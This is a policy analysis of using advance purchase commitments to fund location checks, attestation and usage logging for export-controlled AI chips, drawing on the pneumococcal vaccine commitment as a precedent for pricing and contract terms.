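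The bill's sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Rehman expected the final text in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on December 3 members of the Senate Banking Committee were still trying to include the chip measures, and that their chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time. The deadlines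 and permitted mechanisms could therefore still change.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been much more confident in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports his account that Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. Foster added that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

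Both accounts come from interested parties. The association represents companies that would have to comply, and Foster is recalling private conversations that support his own bill. Nvidia's announcement on November 30 is better evidence than either, because a company would be unlikely to require customers to use a location tool if it thought the basic function was impossible.

But the association's word "untested" is easier to defend. Foster and the association may also be describing different tasks. Locating a chip is an ordinary software problem if its owner cooperates, but if the owner has a laboratory and a strong motive to cheat, it is a hardware security problem that still needs research. CSET itself advises letting companies develop and try different methods before BIS settles on one.

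According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans to go further and propose a law in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. That would require governable chips, and Nvidia's reported confidence about location checks is not evidence that such chips are ready.

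### What a purchase could add to a mandate

A purchase commitment for basic location checks would pay for deployment and testing: firmware for older chips, a network of landmarks, a register of where chips belong, and people to test the system by attacking it. An extra payment for each new chip would be a poor way to fund this work. Nvidia already gives its location-checking software away and has said it will make some customers use it, so most of the money would go to chips that would have had the feature anyway.

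A mandate also has much better coverage, because honest companies will join a voluntary scheme but smugglers won't. A voluntary scheme still helps, because inspectors can skip the data centers that join. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 foreign data centers have diverted chips, and BIS can inspect 100 a year. If it chooses at random, it will visit about five of the 50. If a subsidy persuades 600 honest data centers to adopt reliable checks, BIS can inspect 100 of the other 400 and will visit twelve or thirteen of the 50. But if all 1,000 had to take part and the checks were hard to forge, BIS could go straight to the ones that failed, which would include nearly all of the 50.

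A mandate is less effective at producing anything better than the minimum. Under the committee text, a chipmaker that meets the first standard gains nothing by exceeding it, and may even lose, because showing that a stronger mechanism works could lead the Commerce Department to require it on every exported chip. A purchase commitment could offset this by offering a premium for better security, such as keys that survive a serious attempt to extract them. The commitment might appeal most to an outside firm that makes security hardware, since a later mandate would bring it customers.

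The Commerce Department would have until about December 2028 to assess enhanced mechanisms, and it would find it easier to require one that had already withstood an independent attack and was running in real data centers. A commitment signed in 2027 for a few thousand hardened units could provide evidence of both in time. But CNAS estimates that the engineering would take 18 months to four years, so only the faster projects would be ready by the end of 2028, and a funder would do better to pick a device close to completion.

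A purchase could also cover chips that the mandate doesn't. The committee text applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not those in American data centers. Export officials have little reason to care about these, but an international agreement on AI would need to account for them. A buyer could require location checks in its own computing clusters wherever they are, and could pay to retrofit older chips that Fleet Intelligence can't attest.

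Foreign customers might also object less to location verification if it were purchased rather than mandated. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI, a trade group for technology companies, accepts that there are valid commercial reasons for location verification but argues that a government mandate would make American chips look like instruments of US control and push customers towards other suppliers. Trade groups make similar arguments against many regulations, but this worry is plausible because the data might end up with a foreign government. If a government outside the United States bought the checks for its own data centers, it could choose who ran the landmarks and who saw the results, though its customers would still have to trust the same American chip and firmware.

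Ordinary contracts could cover much of the remaining work. Engineers know how to run servers and keep a register, so BIS or a foundation could hire an operator now and pay by the month. An advance commitment makes more sense for a device that resists key extraction, because nobody yet sells one that has passed an agreed test. The commitment would need to specify how quickly and how often a chip must reply, and how long a well-equipped team gets to try to extract the key before the buyer pays.

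## Attestation and usage logging as products to buy

In a ping-based location check, a chip signs a random number with its secret key. In attestation, it also signs a description of its hardware and software. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs already support attestation. Usage logging is much further from the market and exists mainly as published designs and early prototypes.

### How attestation works

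1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, its root of trust measures each piece of firmware before the chip runs it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. A distant party, called the verifier, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and the measurements together and sends them back with its certificate.
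4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old report. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that the process does nothing for security unless the verifier can withhold something from a chip that fails. A government buyer could withhold payment, for example.

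Nvidia plays most of these roles for its own chips. It signs and hosts the reference values, and it collects the identity of each GPU that uses its attestation service. Intel's separate service verifies the server's main processor but leaves the GPU to Nvidia's service. A customer that worries only about its cloud company can probably accept this arrangement, but a government that suspects Nvidia of working with Washington could not. For that case, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list of genuine keys, so anyone can compare the lists.

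A matching hash shows that the software is an approved version, but not that it is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says a hash becomes meaningful once someone has audited the software behind it. It recommends publishing the software along with a permanent record of each version, so that an operator can't install a malicious version and hide it later.

### What today's chips leave out

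Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn from an Nvidia GPU. Version 3.0 has 31 items for each GPU, including its identity, model, driver and firmware versions, and whether its debugging functions are switched off. An optional item covers the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs. Google Cloud now accepts reports from several GPUs and their switches, so the limits that applied to multi-chip work in early 2025 have at least partly gone.

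None of the 31 items covers how much computation the GPU has done or what kind. A GPU that has spent three months training a frontier model could give the same report as one that has sat idle, apart from their identities and the random number.

Attestation can also reject genuine chips. Nvidia repairs some of its Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the change, so a genuine, working GPU fails the check. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be wrongly rejected. A buyer should therefore set a limit on false failures as well as on missed fakes.

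Current attestation is also weak against the chip's own owner. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated confidential-computing protections. *Technical Options* noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

### What a usage log would record

A log could start with a count of operations, which a chip's existing performance counters might supply. But a developer could still misreport what the operations were for. *Technical Options* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference and 20% for training, when the entire data center works on one training run. A developer could also divide a large run into several smaller ones and claim they are unrelated.

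The proposed solution is to count all the operations that could have contributed to a result. Each chip would keep a table of how many operations it and other chips had performed, and would send the table with any data it passed on. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a table, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and reports the correct total of 3,000. The table would take only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

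A developer could bring a partly trained model into the cluster and call it ordinary data. The log would therefore record the amount and hash of any incoming data, and an auditor could later inspect samples of it.

An operation count doesn't show what kind of work a chip did, so a device could log hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. An inspector would later ask the developer for the full memory contents behind some of the hashes, along with the code and data that led from one snapshot to the next. The developer couldn't make up a different history, because it would have to match the logged hashes.

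The log could also cover the links between chips, which matter most in large training runs. In one version of the design, chips encrypt everything they send each other and need permission from an outside system to connect. That system would then have a record of which chips were used together.

### Checking the log by re-running a sample

An inspector doesn't have to repeat all the work. If a fraction *p* of the log's entries are false and the inspector re-runs *n* entries chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

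1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates what this means in practice:

| Entries re-run | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
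| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

3,000 checks are as informative for a billion entries as for a million, because the formula doesn't include the total number of entries. This makes inspection practical even for very large data centers. But a small percentage can be a lot of computing, since 0.1% of the work of 100,000 chips is as much as 100 chips can do.

A more serious problem is that the inspector can only sample work that is in the log, so an owner who keeps some work out of it could pass every check. Cankaya therefore wants to compare the logged work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. The verifier could also send timed challenges to test whether a machine's memory holds what the owner says it does. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work in a large data center.

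The re-run must also give the same answer as the original. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them up. Cankaya argues that an inspector can reproduce a result exactly if the developer records a few details:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- how the developer divided the work among chips
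- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chip processed together

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. This is encouraging for inference, but it is only weak evidence that an inspector could replay part of a training run on thousands of chips.

Even with exact replay, a hardware fault or software bug can cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a bug, or an honest developer could be accused of cheating because of a random error.

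### What has to stay private

No developer would willingly show a rival government its model weights, training data or customers' conversations. In Cankaya's design, this information never leaves the data center, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives only hashes of it. When the verifier picks a hash to check, the developer feeds the original data into a sealed group of computers inside the data center.

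The group contains at least three small clusters: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the calculation, and a short verdict leaves the building only if they all agree. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, but someone has to guard the clusters very carefully because the verifier's cluster handles the developer's secrets.

The verdict can leave out details. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a signed claim that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without giving the exact number.

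Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, one chip would need nearly three days to prove 300 samples. That might be acceptable for an occasional audit, though frontier models are much larger.

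### Firmware, retrofits and new chips compared

New firmware for existing chips would be the quickest way to add logging. According to *Technical Options*, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which have full access to the rest of the GPU. These processors could in principle count operations or hash memory. But Nvidia GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an AMC for such firmware would effectively be an offer to one company.

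Two other companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have been working on software that needs less help from Nvidia. It uses existing attestation to sign a record of the code and data behind a training run. This makes the record harder to fake, but it doesn't stop the owner from doing other work without the software.

With a network tap, the verifier doesn't need to trust the AI chip. In Cankaya's system, a glass splitter copies the light in the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device hashes the copied data and sends the hashes to the verifier. The developer gets a copy of everything the device sends and can check that no secrets are leaving. Similar equipment is already in commercial use. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network.

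Taps are better suited to inference than to training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so their outside connection carries the prompts and replies that a verifier would want to check. A large training run involves many more chips, which exchange far more data, so the verifier would have to either treat the entire cluster as one unit or install taps on much faster connections.

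Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For 10,000 H100s at Burga's price of $25,000 each, the cost limits would be $25 million and $2.5 million. These are only targets, and Cankaya published the draft partly to find its flaws. Nobody has yet built a hardwired version of the filter that would remove hidden messages from the traffic, and it is still unclear how to install the taps securely or power them. The system would also need guards, cameras and inspections for as long as it ran, so a buyer would have to pay for those as well as the equipment.

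The flexHEG should provide stronger evidence than firmware, but it would take the longest to reach most data centers. In the version for new chips, the chip designer would build a guarantee processor into the chip, ideally on the path of all data entering and leaving it. The processor could recompute a sample of the chip's results. *Technical Options* estimates that it would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to double-check one of that chip's 192 processing units.

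The sealed enclosure around both parts is harder to build. A verifiable chip only needs an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, while a governable chip needs one that disables the chip before the intruder can get around the rules. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Companies have made secure enclosures for small cryptographic devices for decades, and in early 2025 four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but *Technical Options* says a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

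Adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs could take one to four years, and the new chips could take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

| Product | Readiness | Cost | Lead time | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | Attestation is on sale; operation counts are not part of it | No published estimate, but little per chip once someone has written it | None for basic attestation; perhaps two to four years for automatic checks of workloads | Mainly the chip's manufacturer |
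| Network taps | Similar equipment is on sale, but some parts don't exist yet | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Target of weeks or months | Outside firms, with the data center operator's help |
| FlexHEG in new chips | Some components exist, but no complete system | $10 million to $100 million for outside research, plus an extra cost per chip that owners might tolerate at 1% to 2% | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Chip designers |

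Network taps are the best match for an AMC, because several firms could compete to build them and none would need Nvidia's permission. But the design first needs a convincing prototype, and a grant is a better way to pay for one. A flexHEG in new chips is a poor match, because outside firms would depend on Nvidia's cooperation.

A modified network card might be a good compromise. *Technical Options* considers it the most promising component for outside developers, because data center operators can replace it and it handles the traffic between servers. Amazon already puts its own network cards in Nvidia systems. But large cloud companies have built their networks around their existing cards.

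### How large buyers already set security standards

Cloud companies have persuaded chipmakers to add security features without offering to pay extra. One example is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that any company can build into its chips. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and Nvidia soon joined them. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the launch, explains that Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' chips, and AMD wanted them to agree on one.

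After speaking to engineers, SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they bought for their data centers, though neither had announced such a rule. AMD and Nvidia could still see that two of their largest customers wanted Caliptra, which gave them a good reason to build it even without a contract.

Caliptra also adds little to the cost of a chip. The original design took up well under one square millimetre. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete newer version at about 1.6 million logic gates. The project publishes its code and test results, and outside firms verify the design. Microsoft reports "broad adoption" but gives no figures.

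Buyers don't control the design alone. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies make up the technical committee, and major decisions need three quarters of the vote. If each company has one vote, Microsoft and Google need support from AMD or Nvidia to make a major change.

The buyers' requirements have since become more formal. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, published a set of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D., which Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes as the minimum that cloud providers expect. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's auditing service, a root of trust must measure a device's firmware and make the results available for attestation. Caliptra is the preferred design. Firmware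 signatures must also resist attacks by quantum computers, which should reduce the risk of frozen algorithms like those in some older security chips.

Suppliers declare whether they meet the requirements, and outside reviewers check the declarations under an older auditing scheme called S.A.F.E. A device that misses a requirement doesn't automatically fail, because the reviewer records whether it is still secure. This is reasonable for a cloud company, which can read the review and decide what to buy, but it would be too vague for an advance purchase commitment.

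Caliptra adds to the evidence that basic attestation doesn't need a subsidy, but it is only weak evidence that the market will supply usage logs. Cloud companies use attestation to check their suppliers' chips, whereas regulators would use usage logs to check the cloud companies, so the companies that pushed for attestation have little reason to push for logs. A government could still use the same system by writing a logging requirement for its own data centers and hiring the same auditors to check it.

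### Which requirements a buyer could test

A buyer can already write a clear test for basic attestation. They can also write tests for logging, but only some of those would be reliable.

| Requirement | Possible test | Can it be pass-or-fail today? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Request new reports from 1,000 chips, then try altered firmware on some of them | Yes |
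| Genuine chips rarely fail attestation | Run 1,000 chips for three months, with normal repairs and updates, and count the false failures | Yes |
| The operation count is accurate | Run work of a known size and compare it with the log | Yes, if the owner cooperates |
| An inspector can reproduce the results | Re-run a random sample | Yes for inference on some small models; unproven for large training runs |
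| The log identifies the kind of computation | Run a secret mixture of training and inference, some of it in disguise | Only for the examples in the test |
| The log leaves nothing out | Pay experts to hide work from it | No |
| The device resists tampering | Pay experts to attack it | Partly |
| The device leaks no secrets | Compare everything it sends with the agreed output | Partly |

A system that identifies the kind of computation a chip is running is difficult to test because developers can change how they work. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used data such as power and memory use to distinguish training from inference. A buyer could set a pass mark for such a system, but a developer could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed as a permitted one. A system that scores well on today's examples might therefore perform poorly a year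 later.

For tamper resistance, a buyer could borrow from FIPS 140, since laboratories already use it to test small security devices. *Technical Options* suggests a similar certificate for the guarantee processor. But the buyer would still have to write a standard for an enclosure around a full-size AI chip.

No test can show that a complicated chip has no hidden flaws. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a good reason to prefer systems in which each side uses its own devices to check the other's.

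A contract could still pay for tamper resistance or a complete log if the product survived an attack by a named team with a fixed budget and deadline. But passing would show only that this team failed, so the buyer should hold back some of the money to fund repairs if a later team succeeds.

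## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and how its price was set

The first AMC was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007. At the time, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, where it cost more than $70 a dose, according to IP-Watch's *GAVI, Gates Deploy Industry-Favoured Incentive for Vaccines to Poor Countries* (2009). Vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials.

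AMCs were originally meant to start research on diseases such as malaria, for which there was no good vaccine. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the funders chose the pneumococcal vaccine, which was nearly finished, because they wanted a quicker success. The main task was therefore to get firms to complete their trials and build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries.

### What the contracts required

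Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the commitment. UNICEF ordered the doses, and the World Bank held the donors' money. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, Italy pledged $635 million, the UK $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each.

Most of the legal terms are in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), which revised the original contract of June 2009. The cap on the tail price comes from Gavi's *How it works*.

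| Term | What it required |
|---|---|
| Supply | At least 10 million doses a year for ten years, starting within five years of signing |
| Share of the fund | The supplier's promised yearly supply divided by 200 million doses |
| Early price | $7 a dose, including the top-up, until the supplier had used up its share |
| Tail price | At most $3.50 a dose after that, with possible increases for inflation |
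| Guaranteed orders | 20% of a year's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third |

The specification was short and testable. A vaccine had to cover the strains that cause at least 60% of invasive disease in the target region, including the three most common. It had to work in children under two, with a first dose at six weeks or earlier and no more than three doses in the first year. It also had to last 24 months in an ordinary refrigerator.

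A vaccine had to pass two reviews. WHO first checked its quality and safety through prequalification, the process it already used for vaccines that UN agencies buy. An independent committee then decided whether the vaccine met the specification. The panel that chose the committee's members included two vaccine industry bodies alongside Gavi, the World Bank and WHO.

Firms couldn't appeal against the committee's decision, and Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) required them to accept that it might reject a vaccine that met the conditions. This seems to invite hold-up, since a firm could spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lose the subsidy at the committee's discretion. But the committee could never make the specification's requirements stricter, though it could relax them if no firm was able to meet them in time.

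### One supplier's case

In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. Each firm's share of the fund follows from the contract:

- 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15% of the fund
- 15% × $1.5 billion = $225 million
- $225 million ÷ $3.50 = about 64 million doses with a top-up
- 64 million ÷ 300 million = about 21% of the firm's ten-year supply

If UNICEF bought all 300 million doses, the firm would receive $1.05 billion at the tail price plus the $225 million in top-ups, an average of $4.25 a dose. The AMC fund would provide less than a fifth of the firm's revenue. Gavi's ordinary budget would cover most of the rest, and the countries that used the vaccine would pay a small share.

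UNICEF guaranteed very little of this revenue. Its minimum orders were 6 million doses in the first year, 4.5 million in the second and 3 million in the third, which together made up 4.5% of the ten-year supply. After that, UNICEF could stop buying without owing the firm anything. Most of the deal was therefore a promise about price rather than an advance purchase commitment in the strict sense.

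A firm will take part if it expects to recover its costs:

*p* × *M* ≥ *R* + *K*

Here *p* is the probability that the vaccine succeeds and *M* is the firm's total margin on its sales, discounted because money received later is worth less. *R* is the remaining cost of development and *K* is the cost of factory capacity. The formula assumes that the firm pays for both before it knows whether the vaccine will succeed.

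Suppose a dose costs $2 to make, the firm discounts future income by 10% a year, and UNICEF buys the full 30 million doses every year. The margins are then worth about $470 million with the top-up and $277 million without it. Suppose also that finishing the trials costs $50 million and the factory costs $250 million. With the top-up, the firm will take part if it puts its chance of success at 64% or more, but without the top-up it would refuse even if success were certain.

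However, if the firm could count only on the minimum orders, its margins would be worth just $57 million, so it had to trust that countries would want the vaccine and that Gavi would keep paying for it. Gavi made this more believable by promising $1.3 billion of its own money through 2015, as IP-Watch reported.

A later deal with Pfizer suggests that a supplier may accept a lower price in exchange for firmer orders. In 2013, Pfizer agreed to cut its tail price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then to $3.30, even on doses it had already contracted to supply. In return, Gavi guaranteed payment of the tail price on 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015, according to its *1st supply agreements*.

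### Why a nearly finished vaccine needs a different reward

In the original design, a supplier would have received a top-up on every dose until the fund ran out. As in the sensor example, this design gives a sole supplier no reason to build a bigger factory if the unspent money earns interest. Kremer and colleagues find the same result when several suppliers compete, provided they would have used all their capacity anyway.

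Gavi avoided this problem by tying each firm's share of the fund to the supply it promised, as Gavi's economic advisers recommended. A firm earned $7.5 million for each million doses of yearly supply it promised, so it could not collect the whole fund by building a small factory and waiting.

An even stronger incentive is to pay nothing unless the supplier delivers a fixed quantity. In the model, this can lead the firm to build as much capacity as the funder would choose if it owned the firm. The US government's contract for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was similar. Paying for the factory is riskier, because the firm could build a shabby one or sell it for another use after collecting the money.

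Research is different because the firm's main decision is whether to do it at all. The size of the reward matters more than how it varies with capacity, so the original design can work. In the model, the firm invests if:

research cost ≤ expected profit without the fund + β × the fund

β is the firm's share of the gains when it bargains with the funder over sales. Suppose research costs $800 million, the firm would otherwise expect a profit of $200 million before research costs, and β is one half. The fund then has to be $1.2 billion to cover a gap of $600 million, because the firm expects to bargain away half of the subsidy's value. This fund would get the vaccine invented, but the firm would still build too small a factory. A distant product therefore needs a reward for capacity as well.

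One problem with nearly finished products is that the firm knows its production costs and the funder doesn't. The economists advising on the pneumococcal AMC interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but still struggled to narrow the range of plausible costs. If a product hasn't been invented yet, the firm may know as little as the funder. If so, the funder doesn't have to pay extra to allow for costs that only the firm knows, and that saving can sometimes exceed the cost of the research.

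### What happened after the launch

Gavi signed contracts with three suppliers before the offer expired in 2020:

| Supplier | First contract | Total promised per year | Share of the fund | Tail price by June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | March 2010 | 72 million doses | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Pfizer | March 2010 | 93 million doses | $697.5 million | $2.90 in four-dose vials |
| Serum Institute of India | June 2020 | 10 million doses | $75 million | $2.00 in five-dose vials |

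By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the young children in Gavi countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but some of those children would have received it without an AMC. They acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment.

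Their best evidence on additionality is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked this ratio from the year of the vaccine's global introduction. Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If they had caught up as slowly as they did for rotavirus, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized against pneumococcus, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

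The researchers, who had helped design the AMC, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with only one other vaccine, which they chose from six candidates. They give reasons for rejecting the other five, but two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons besides an AMC. They also measure the pneumococcal vaccine's delay from 2008, although an older pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and this makes the delay look shorter. *Unjournal evals*, a forum post about evaluating the paper, describes the paper's estimates as "spreadsheet empirics" and notes that it did not go through full peer review. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to the AMC.

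The AMC could have been good value even if it caused only a small part of the difference from rotavirus. Assuming the extra doses cost $3.50 each and the AMC cost the full $1.5 billion, each additional year of healthy life cost about $180 if the AMC caused the entire difference, and about $1,300 if it caused only a tenth. By WHO's standard, an intervention was highly cost-effective in Gavi countries if it cost less than $1,638 per year of healthy life, their average income per person in 2009.

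Supply was often short in the early years. In July 2013, Gavi's contracts provided for 335 million doses from 2013 to 2015, but its later figures for those years add up to only about 277 million. Slow demand may explain part of the gap, but Médecins Sans Frontières' medicines-access arm (MSF Access Campaign, 2020) found that the manufacturers' capacity did not meet full demand. Kremer and colleagues agree that demand sometimes outpaced the contracts, but say shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse.

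Some of the delay was deliberate: UNICEF ordered less than the forecast demand in its first four rounds of contracts, partly to keep money available for new suppliers. After the first round, 70% of the fund was still unallocated. Kremer and colleagues think that offering the full amount sooner could have produced greater health benefits, but that the reserved money may have encouraged Serum Institute to enter the market.

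Serum Institute joined the AMC 13 years after the donors made their pledges. It was the first supplier from a developing country, and its price of $2 a dose was 43% below the original cap, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). But it had also received substantial push funding, so its entry is only weak evidence that the AMC worked. After its contract, $187.5 million of the fund remained. Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* reports that $177.5 million from the commitment was to go to COVAX, an international programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

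India, the largest missing customer, didn't adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that if India had used it as widely as another vaccine that Gavi supported there, the programme would have reached 53% more children by 2018. Countries typically paid only about $0.20 a dose themselves, but even this may have been too much if it discouraged a country as large as India.

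### Did the commitment overpay?

GSK and Pfizer received more than four fifths of the fund. *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (The Pharma Letter, 2020) describes their vaccines as "at the brink of market entry" when the AMC began. MSF Access Campaign argues that the $3.50 cap might have been lower if manufacturers had shared more data on their costs and the designers had consulted more experts on economics and the vaccine industry. It adds that Pfizer and GSK had cut their prices by only about 15% in ten years, and that countries may not be able to afford the vaccine once they lose Gavi's support. Kremer and colleagues cite Light, who objected to the high cost of AMCs in general in 2005, before the donors made their pledges.

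The economists reply that the right benchmark is the lowest price at which a firm will take part. This can be much higher than manufacturing cost, because the firm has to pay for its factory and may worry that a low price for Gavi will lead richer customers to demand one too. Some lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose outside the AMC, and the US government was paying $137.

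They also argue that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. If Gavi had offered $2 instead of $3.50, it would have saved $1.50 per dose but might have ended up with no vaccine. They estimate that each dose gives 0.063 years of healthy life. Spent elsewhere at $1,638 per healthy year, the $1.50 would buy less than 0.001 years. The lower offer is therefore worth making only if it has less than a 1.5% chance of driving the firms away.

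This argument is persuasive unless the money could do much more good elsewhere. If Gavi could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150, the lower offer would be worthwhile at any risk of refusal up to 25%. The calculation also assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gavi could have started at $2 and raised its offer if nobody accepted, so a refusal might have delayed the programme by a year or two rather than ended it. A delay would still have led to many deaths, and firms that expected a better offer would have had a reason to wait for it.

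In hindsight, the price was probably higher than necessary for at least one of the firms. Kremer and colleagues accept this, since both firms took part even though their manufacturing costs probably differed greatly, and both kept supplying the vaccine after their tail prices had fallen to about $3. But they defend the decision the designers made with the information they had.

How much the firms gained depends on costs that outsiders can't see. In the example above, a firm with a 90% chance of success needs margins worth $333 million to cover its $300 million in costs. The commitment offers $470 million, so the firm could do without about 70% of the top-up's value. If the factory costs $350 million instead of $250 million, though, the firm needs $444 million, and nearly all of the top-up is necessary. A funder that doesn't know the factory's cost will either overpay sometimes or risk getting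 no vaccine.

More competition would have helped lower the price. Suppliers could bid below the cap, but GSK and Pfizer both bid exactly $3.50 in the first two rounds. With only two eligible suppliers and demand exceeding supply, neither had much reason to go lower. The fund didn't reward a lower tail price either, because a supplier's share of it depended only on volume. UNICEF did consider price when choosing between offers, but price has little effect when UNICEF needs every dose both suppliers can make.

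### Terms that could carry over to chips

The easiest terms to copy are those that make the promise credible. An independent institution could hold the money for a chip commitment, as the World Bank did for vaccines, and a committee could judge each device against a published specification. The committee would need to be more independent of suppliers than Gavi's was, because few companies make AI chips and most of the experts have worked for one of them. It should also be required to accept any device that meets the specification. GSK and Pfizer could tolerate some discretion by the committee because their products were nearly finished, but a start-up's investors might not.

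Gavi could build on WHO's existing process for checking vaccines. A chip commitment would first have to pay for a standard for tamper-resistant enclosures, because none exists.

The rule that the specification can only get looser would be dangerous for security hardware. It protects suppliers from a buyer that keeps raising its demands, but someone may discover a new way to break a device after it passes. The suspension clause in Gavi's deed is a better model. Gavi and the World Bank could stop payments if a vaccine lost its licence or its WHO approval, and resume them once the supplier had fixed the problem. A chip buyer could likewise suspend payments for a device after a successful attack, without changing the standard for devices that are still secure.

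Linking the subsidy to promised supply makes sense for devices that outside firms would manufacture, such as network taps. A firm that promised enough taps for 50 data centers would get five times as much as one that promised enough for ten. The link would do less for security features built into new AI chips, because their supply depends on TSMC's factories and on demand for AI, and no plausible subsidy for security would change either very much.

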